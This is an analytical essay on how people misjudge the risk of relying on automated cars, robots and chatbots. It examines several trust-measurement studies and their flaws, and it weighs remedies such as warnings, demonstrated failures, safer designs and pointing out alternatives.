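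A score for relational risk is roughly an estimate of loss times probability, but it has no unit, so we can't subtract a rating of 5 out of 7 from an actual risk of 30. The rating also doesn't show whether a person is wrong about the loss or the probability. One person might give a 5 because she fears a rare but terrible crash, and another because he expects frequent small bumps.

Researchers could avoid this problem by asking about probability and loss separately. They could ask a person how many of the next 100 trips in these conditions she expects to go wrong, and then how much worse off a failure would leave her than a success. If she answers 5 trips and a loss of 40, her estimated risk is 2, and researchers can work out how much the error in each answer contributes to the gap. The question about loss is easiest in an experiment with money. Outside the laboratory, people may find it hard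 to put an injury and a late arrival on the same scale.

Behaviour can show how perceived risk changes during an interaction. *Modelling perceived risk and trust in driving automation* examines how people respond when an automated car meets merging and braking vehicles. Participants' continuous ratings of risk matched the ratings they gave aloud after each event. Braking was a good sign that someone perceived high risk and had little trust in the automation. Pupil size was related to perceived risk only in the most critical events. Heart rate rose during the events, but no more in the critical ones than in the others.

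Braking is a convenient measure because a car can record it without interrupting the driver. The absence of braking is much less informative, because a driver who doesn't brake may think the risk is low, may accept a high risk, or may not be looking at the road.

### The actual risk

An experiment presented at a human factors conference in 2022 tried to calculate the risk of using automation from its results. Sixteen people drove in a simulator with automation that controlled either their speed alone or both speed and steering. They lost 2 points for drifting out of position, 50 for hitting a vehicle and 100 for hitting a pedestrian. The researchers then calculated a ratio for each driver:

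Relative risk = points lost with automation on / (points lost with automation off + 1)

The 1 prevents division by zero when a driver loses no points on her own. The ratio accounts for severity because a collision takes away more points than a drift. It also compares the automation with the driver's own driving, which the risk equation leaves out. The researchers interpreted a ratio above 1 as a reason to switch the automation off.

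That advice can be wrong because the ratio is based on total points lost, regardless of how long the automation was on. Suppose a driver uses the automation for ten minutes and loses 40 points, then drives by herself for two minutes and loses 20. Her ratio is 40/21, or about 1.9, so the advice would be to drive by herself. But she lost 4 points a minute with the automation and 10 a minute without it.

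The results suggest that this happened in the experiment. People scored better with the more reliable automation, yet after about four minutes its ratio was higher than that of the less reliable automation, probably because people used the more reliable one more. Dividing each total by the time spent driving would remove this error, but a second would remain because drivers choose when to take over. If they do so mainly on difficult stretches, their own driving will look more dangerous than it is.

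There may have been some real overtrust early in the drive. Participants knew what the automation controlled but not how reliable it was, and the weakest drivers lost many points using it in the first few minutes. The researchers suggest that people expected too much of the automation until they had seen it fail. But they didn't ask drivers what they expected, and they acknowledge that a points system can't represent a risk such as losing a life.

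Rare failures are a more serious problem for any measure based on results. Suppose a robot has a one in 10,000 chance on each trip of an accident that causes a loss of 100,000. This adds 10 to the risk of every trip, as much as a 10% chance of losing 100. But a thousand test trips would have about a 90% chance of including no such accident, and testers relying on the robot's log would then estimate this part of the risk as zero. To rule out an accident rate above one in 10,000 with the usual 95% confidence, they would need about 30,000 trips without an accident. They would have to start again whenever an update changed how the robot behaved.

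*Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* recommends that evaluations take account of rare but serious events, since one unexplained lunge may matter more than many ordinary trials. It also shows how engineers can estimate part of the loss without waiting for injuries. For a robot that touches people, they can calculate a safety margin from the contact force:

Margin = 1 − (contact force / highest allowable force)

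If the limit is 100 newtons, the margin is 0.2 when the robot would press with 80 newtons and −0.2 when it would press with 120, which exceeds the limit. The limits usually come from controlled impact and compression tests, and they depend on the person and the body part. A robot that works near a premature baby's head, for example, needs evidence specific to that baby's vulnerability.

The robot can't predict the force exactly, so the paper proposes that it estimate a cautious lower bound on the margin and act only if that bound is above zero. In testing, the actual margin should fall below the bound in no more than a chosen share of trials, such as 5%. The rule covers both how likely and how severe a contact might be, but it treats two robots alike if each exceeds the limit in 5% of trials, even if one leaves a bruise and the other breaks a bone.

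### Driver assistance

Driver assistance raises the same problems on public roads. By 2018, Tesla was telling drivers to stay attentive while its Autopilot system was on, but many videos showed people sitting in the back seat at highway speed. They seem to have thought the car was very unlikely to need them.

When a driver is supposed to supervise the automation, a crash usually takes two failures: the automation makes a dangerous error and the driver doesn't correct it. The failure probability is therefore

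p = chance of a dangerous error × chance that the driver misses it

If a car's automation makes a dangerous error on one trip in 1,000, the risk in that same car still depends very heavily on the driver's behaviour.

| Driver | Share of errors missed | Chance of a crash per trip |
|---|---|---|
| Watches the road | 1% | 1 in 100,000 |
| Looks at a phone | 50% | 1 in 2,000 |
| Sits in the back seat | 100% | 1 in 1,000 |

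A crash rate for all users combines these groups, so even an accurate rate can give nearly every user the wrong estimate of their own risk. If drivers watch the road on 90% of trips and look at a phone on the other 10%, the overall rate is about one crash in 17,000 trips. A driver who relies on this figure underestimates her chance of a crash by a factor of more than eight if she looks at her phone, and overestimates it by a factor of about six if she watches the road.

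Official records inform different parts of the calculation. The number of crashes per distance driven helps to estimate the failure probability. Evidence of misuse, such as how often drivers look away, helps explain why that probability differs between drivers. Injury and death records help to estimate the loss when a crash happens. Regulators need all of these because automation could make crashes less common but more severe. If crashes became half as frequent but three times as harmful on average, the risk would rise by half.

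Inattention affects the size of the loss as well as its probability. A driver who brakes late may still hit the car in front, but at a lower speed. In one fatal crash, Autopilot did not recognise another vehicle, and the car hit it at full speed. Failures like this also give drivers little chance to learn from smaller mistakes, because the car may seem to work perfectly until it crashes.

### Tracking the gap during use

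Some researchers have tried to build systems that monitor trust as it changes. Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026), in *CRiDiT*, tested one on a chatbot that helped people with legal, financial and hiring tasks. The system gives the user's trust a score, H, and the machine's trustworthiness a score, M, both between 0 and 1. It then calculates

Gap = H − M

The user overtrusts the chatbot if the gap is above a chosen threshold, and undertrusts it if the gap is below the negative of that threshold. Most of the human score comes from whether she accepts or rejects each answer, and the rest comes from ratings, such as how reliable she found the answer. An observer enters the evidence for the machine score, such as a flaw in an answer.

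Both scores are meant to be probabilities that the system is trustworthy. If we read them as the believed and actual chance of a good answer, the gap equals p − pₑ, the amount by which the user underestimates the failure probability. This is one of the two errors that the risk equation separates. One session, by a user new to legal work, shows how the gap can change.

| Step | What changed | Human score | Machine score | Gap |
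|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Starting values | 0.658 | 0.925 | −0.267 |
| 4 | The user's trust rose | 0.876 | 0.730 | +0.146 |
| 5 | The observer introduced a flaw | 0.876 | 0.492 | +0.384 |
| 6 | The user reacted to the flaw | 0.650 | 0.492 | +0.158 |
| 8 | The chatbot received a correction | 0.695 | 0.730 | −0.035 |
| 9 | The user found an inconsistency | 0.650 | 0.730 | −0.080 |
| 10 | An explanation had followed | 0.737 | 0.730 | +0.007 |

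Some of these gaps come from the method. The machine score started at 0.925 because the underlying language model had scored that on a general knowledge test, which shows little about its legal work. All 15 users were therefore counted as undertrusting the chatbot before it had answered anything. At step 5, the machine score fell before the user had seen the flawed answer, so she could not react until the next step.

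Ding and colleagues also made a mistake in scoring the starting questionnaire. They did not reverse the items on privacy concerns and risk aversion, so users who were more worried about privacy or more averse to risk received higher trust scores.

The system accounts for the severity of a mistake mainly through its threshold, the gap at which it responds, which was 0.06 for legal tasks, 0.07 for financial ones and 0.08 for hiring. If each threshold is meant to represent the same underestimate of risk, these values imply that a legal mistake does only a third more harm than a hiring mistake. The system does not respond to a gap of 0.05 in any of the three settings. If a mistake could cost the user 10,000, that gap would mean underestimating the expected loss by 500.

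The lower threshold did not make the system more responsive in legal work. Gaps there were smaller, so they crossed the threshold on 64% of legal steps, compared with 82% of financial steps and 69% of hiring steps. Observers could rate a flaw's severity, but the rating affected only how strongly the flaw counted as evidence against the machine. A rare but disastrous flaw could therefore lower the score by the same amount as a common, minor one.

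A controller for humanoid robots concentrates on the probability of an accident. Wen (2026), in *Toward Machine Risk Perception*, proposes that the robot should count warning signs, such as a slipping foot or a sudden twist of the torso. If it detects q signs of m different kinds within a short time, it estimates the probability of an accident as

P = (1 − e^(−cq)) / (1 + e^(−a(m − b)))

Trust = 1 − P

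The constant b sets how many kinds of sign it takes for the probability to rise steeply, a sets how steep the rise is, and c sets how much repeated signs add. Wen simulated a robot about to fall onto a person, with a = 1.6, b = 2 and c = 1.2.

| Time | New warning sign | Accident probability | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | Foot slips | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| 0.48 seconds | Torso twists | 0.46 | 0.54 |
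| 1.12 seconds | Centre of mass moves too far sideways | 0.81 | 0.19 |

When trust falls below 0.3, the robot cancels its next step, extends its arms, adjusts its joints and locks its balance. In the simulation, these actions prevented the fall. Wen presents the example as an illustration and reports no test on a real robot.

The result depends heavily on the constants. Wen correctly reports that the general pattern remains when b changes by 1, but the robot's response can change completely. With b = 3, the accident probability after the third sign is 0.49 and trust is 0.51, so the robot never starts its safety actions. With b = 1, trust is already down to 0.24 after the second sign.

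We can't tell from the evidence behind the model which value is right. Wen collected 126 events from research papers, industry reports and videos, and counted a deviation as a warning sign only if a hazard followed. The collection doesn't show how often a humanoid's foot slips and no hazard follows, so we can't interpret 0.81 as the share of slips that end in an accident.

The controller has no term for severity, so it would apply the same trust threshold to a robot startling someone as to a robot falling onto them. Suppose a startle has a loss of 10 and a fall has a loss of 1,000, and the robot should act when the risk exceeds 50. It would never need to act to prevent a startle, but it should act to prevent a fall once the probability exceeds 0.05. The first slip, with a probability of 0.12, would therefore trigger action more than a second earlier than in the simulation. However, a robot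 that froze at every slip might be too slow to be useful.

Wen also uses "trust" differently from the other researchers, to mean the robot's confidence in itself. It therefore covers only the actual risk, not a person's estimate of it. A worker beside the robot may not know that its confidence has just fallen.

### Remedies for a low estimate of failure

The most direct remedy is to let people see the robot fail before they depend on it. In Satterfield's experiments, people trusted an autonomous teammate less after it failed in training, and Satterfield recommends using training to combat complacency. But the effect may not last. In the study of the cat-feeding robot, a video of a bad performance lowered trust at first, but a week of flawless service removed most of the difference. People may therefore need reminders after the first demonstration.

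Telling people that a machine can fail is easier than showing them, but the evidence suggests that it often doesn't reduce overtrust. Whenever a user seemed to overtrust the chatbot, CRiDiT displayed the message "Please verify the output carefully. The system can make mistakes." On its own, the message left the human score unchanged on 21 of 26 steps. In the staged fire, some participants followed the robot even after a researcher had told them it was broken.

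The chatbot's warning may have failed because most people already know that a chatbot can make mistakes, and the warning gave no details about how often or on which questions. A guide robot could give a more specific warning, such as that it gets lost on three in ten trips through smoke. The human score is also an insensitive measure of the warning's effect, because it would have changed very little if users had become less confident but still accepted the answer.

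Explanations can even increase the trust of users who already trust too much. When users overtrusted the chatbot, prompting it to add an explanation raised the human score on three of four steps and narrowed the gap on only one. Corrections narrowed the gap on all six steps where the chatbot received them, but they did this by raising the machine score, and the human score still rose on three of the six. In terms of the risk equation, the corrections mostly brought the actual probability of failure closer to the user's estimate.

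Repairing the machine is a good way to close the gap if the repair works. In this study, the machine score rose because the observer recorded a correction, which isn't independent evidence that the answer was now right. The observers also chose when to intervene, often after trust had fallen, so the study doesn't compare corrections and explanations fairly.

A warning at the right moment may work better than a general one. A car could tell its driver that the automation is less certain about an approaching left turn and suggest that she take over. This would correct her estimate of the risk at the turn without making her doubt the system on a clear road. The warnings would need to be accurate, because frequent false alarms make people less likely to respond.

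Designers can also prevent wrong estimates of risk. A human-like face or manner may lead people to expect human-like responses, so a plainer design could help when the robot lacks the abilities such features suggest.

### Remedies for a low estimate of harm

A person who underestimates the loss from a failure needs to know how severe it could be. For example, the parent of a child who uses an exoskeleton might need to know that a fall on the stairs could break the child's hip, even if the device rarely falls. A failure rate alone doesn't include this information. Researchers have seldom tested this remedy, because in most experiments they tell every participant what is at stake.

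*The Mediating Effects of Emotions on Trust through Risk Perception* (2025) provides some evidence on how risk information in general affects trust. Before a simulated drive in an automated car, some participants received information that made the risk seem high, others received information that made it seem low, and a control group received neither. Compared with the control group, high-risk information lowered trust (p = 0.017) and low-risk information raised it (p < 0.001). These differences were unlikely to be due to chance, but the p-values don't measure how large they were.

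When the car made errors, perceived risk rose less among people who had received the high-risk information than in the control group, perhaps because the information had led them to expect some errors.

The same result shows how a remedy for overtrust can lead to undertrust. Information can lower trust whether or not the car is safe, and a few good drives don't establish how safe it is. Without an independent measure of the actual risk, we can't tell whether a fall in trust corrects overtrust or causes undertrust. A trust score also can't show whether participants changed their estimates of how likely a crash was or how much harm it would do.

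A warning meant to correct an underestimate of risk can cause an overestimate. In the smoke-filled building, the robot fails on 30% of trips and a failure causes a loss of 100, so the actual risk is 30. A visitor who cares only about average outcomes should accept a risk of up to 50, but she thinks the robot fails on only 5% of trips. If a dramatic warning raises her estimate to 60%, she will refuse to follow the robot and end up with 50 on average instead of 70. If she hears the true failure rate, she will estimate the risk correctly and still follow.

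In the legal session with the chatbot, the gap was within the threshold after the correction at step 8. The user then noticed an inconsistency in the corrected answer, her trust fell, and the gap reached −0.080, which is small but counts as undertrust. The human score fell after three of the study's nine corrections. Ding and colleagues suggest that a correction can reveal a flaw the user hadn't noticed.

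Engineers can also reduce the loss. A lighter robot with rounded surfaces and joints that give way will do less harm if it hits someone. Suppose a person estimates the risk of contact with a robot at 2 when it is really 30. If a softer design halves the loss, the actual risk falls to 15 and the gap falls from 28 to 13, even if the person's estimate stays the same. This may be the only remedy that works for someone who ignores warnings.

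### When no other choice comes to mind

Better risk estimates won't help people who don't realise they can refuse to follow a robot. Few participants in the staged fire noticed the exit sign. They might have left by another route if the robot had reminded them that the door they had entered through was behind them.

This remedy lets the person compare following the robot with an alternative. It leaves the loss and the probability in the risk equation unchanged. In the original example of the unfamiliar building, finding her own way is worth 80 and following the robot is worth 70 on average. She could know the robot's exact failure rate and still follow it if finding her own way never occurred to her.

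In its virtual reality experiments, Wagner's group tells every participant that they may use any exit, so the experiments can't show how much this instruction helps. A direct test would repeat the staged fire and have the robot mention the other door to a randomly chosen half of the participants. If many more of them left by that door than in the other half, the original participants had probably overlooked it. If nearly everyone still followed the robot, a lack of alternatives would poorly explain their behaviour.

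The alternative also has to be safe. If the fire has blocked the familiar door, a robot that directs people to it could put them in danger. A robot that has no information about the fire's location should tell people that.

### A robot that recognises trust

Wagner and colleagues argue that a robot should detect when people trust it too much and discourage them from taking the risk. It first has to detect that someone is trusting it at all. Under their conditions for trust, it can do this by looking for a choice that leaves the person better off if the robot performs and worse off if it doesn't.

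The investment game with the Nao robot tested this ability. The robot played ten rounds with each of ten partners, all played by the experimenter in different costumes. Five were dressed as doctors in green uniforms and five as firefighters in brown, with various combinations of hair, beards and headgear. Each chip represented $5.

The doctors represented people who did not trust the robot, and they returned four chips whatever it invested. The robot first invested all four of its chips, which left it with four and the doctor with eight. It then learned to invest only two, which left it with six and the doctor with two.

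The firefighters began the same way, but in the sixth round they signalled their trust by returning everything. The robot finished that round with 8 chips and the firefighter with none, instead of the 2 he would normally have kept.

The robot detected a higher return than it had predicted, checked the conditions for trust and invested more. Both players earned more than when the robot skipped this check.

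This scripted game was much simpler than a real encounter. The robot already knew the payoffs, and the uniforms separated the two groups perfectly, so it could easily learn which people to expect generosity from. A real partner might return everything by mistake, out of kindness, or to trick the robot into investing more. Wagner and colleagues acknowledge that the test was limited and call for more realistic ones.

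An evacuation robot would have a harder task because nobody gives it the outcome matrix. It would have to work out whether the person knows another exit, how badly smoke could hurt her, and whether she is following the robot or just walking in the same direction.

Recognising trust is also not enough to recognise overtrust, because a person who follows a guide robot may have underestimated the risk, or may know the risk and accept it.

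The robot could find out more by telling her how often it fails, what a failure would mean and where the other exit is. If she then leaves, she had probably underestimated the risk or overlooked the exit. If she stays, she may accept the risk, or she may not have believed or understood what the robot told her. A fire would leave little time for this conversation, so it would be better to have it when she enters the building. The robot's figures would also have to be right, because wrongly giving its failure rate as 5% would confirm the mistake that made her overtrust it.
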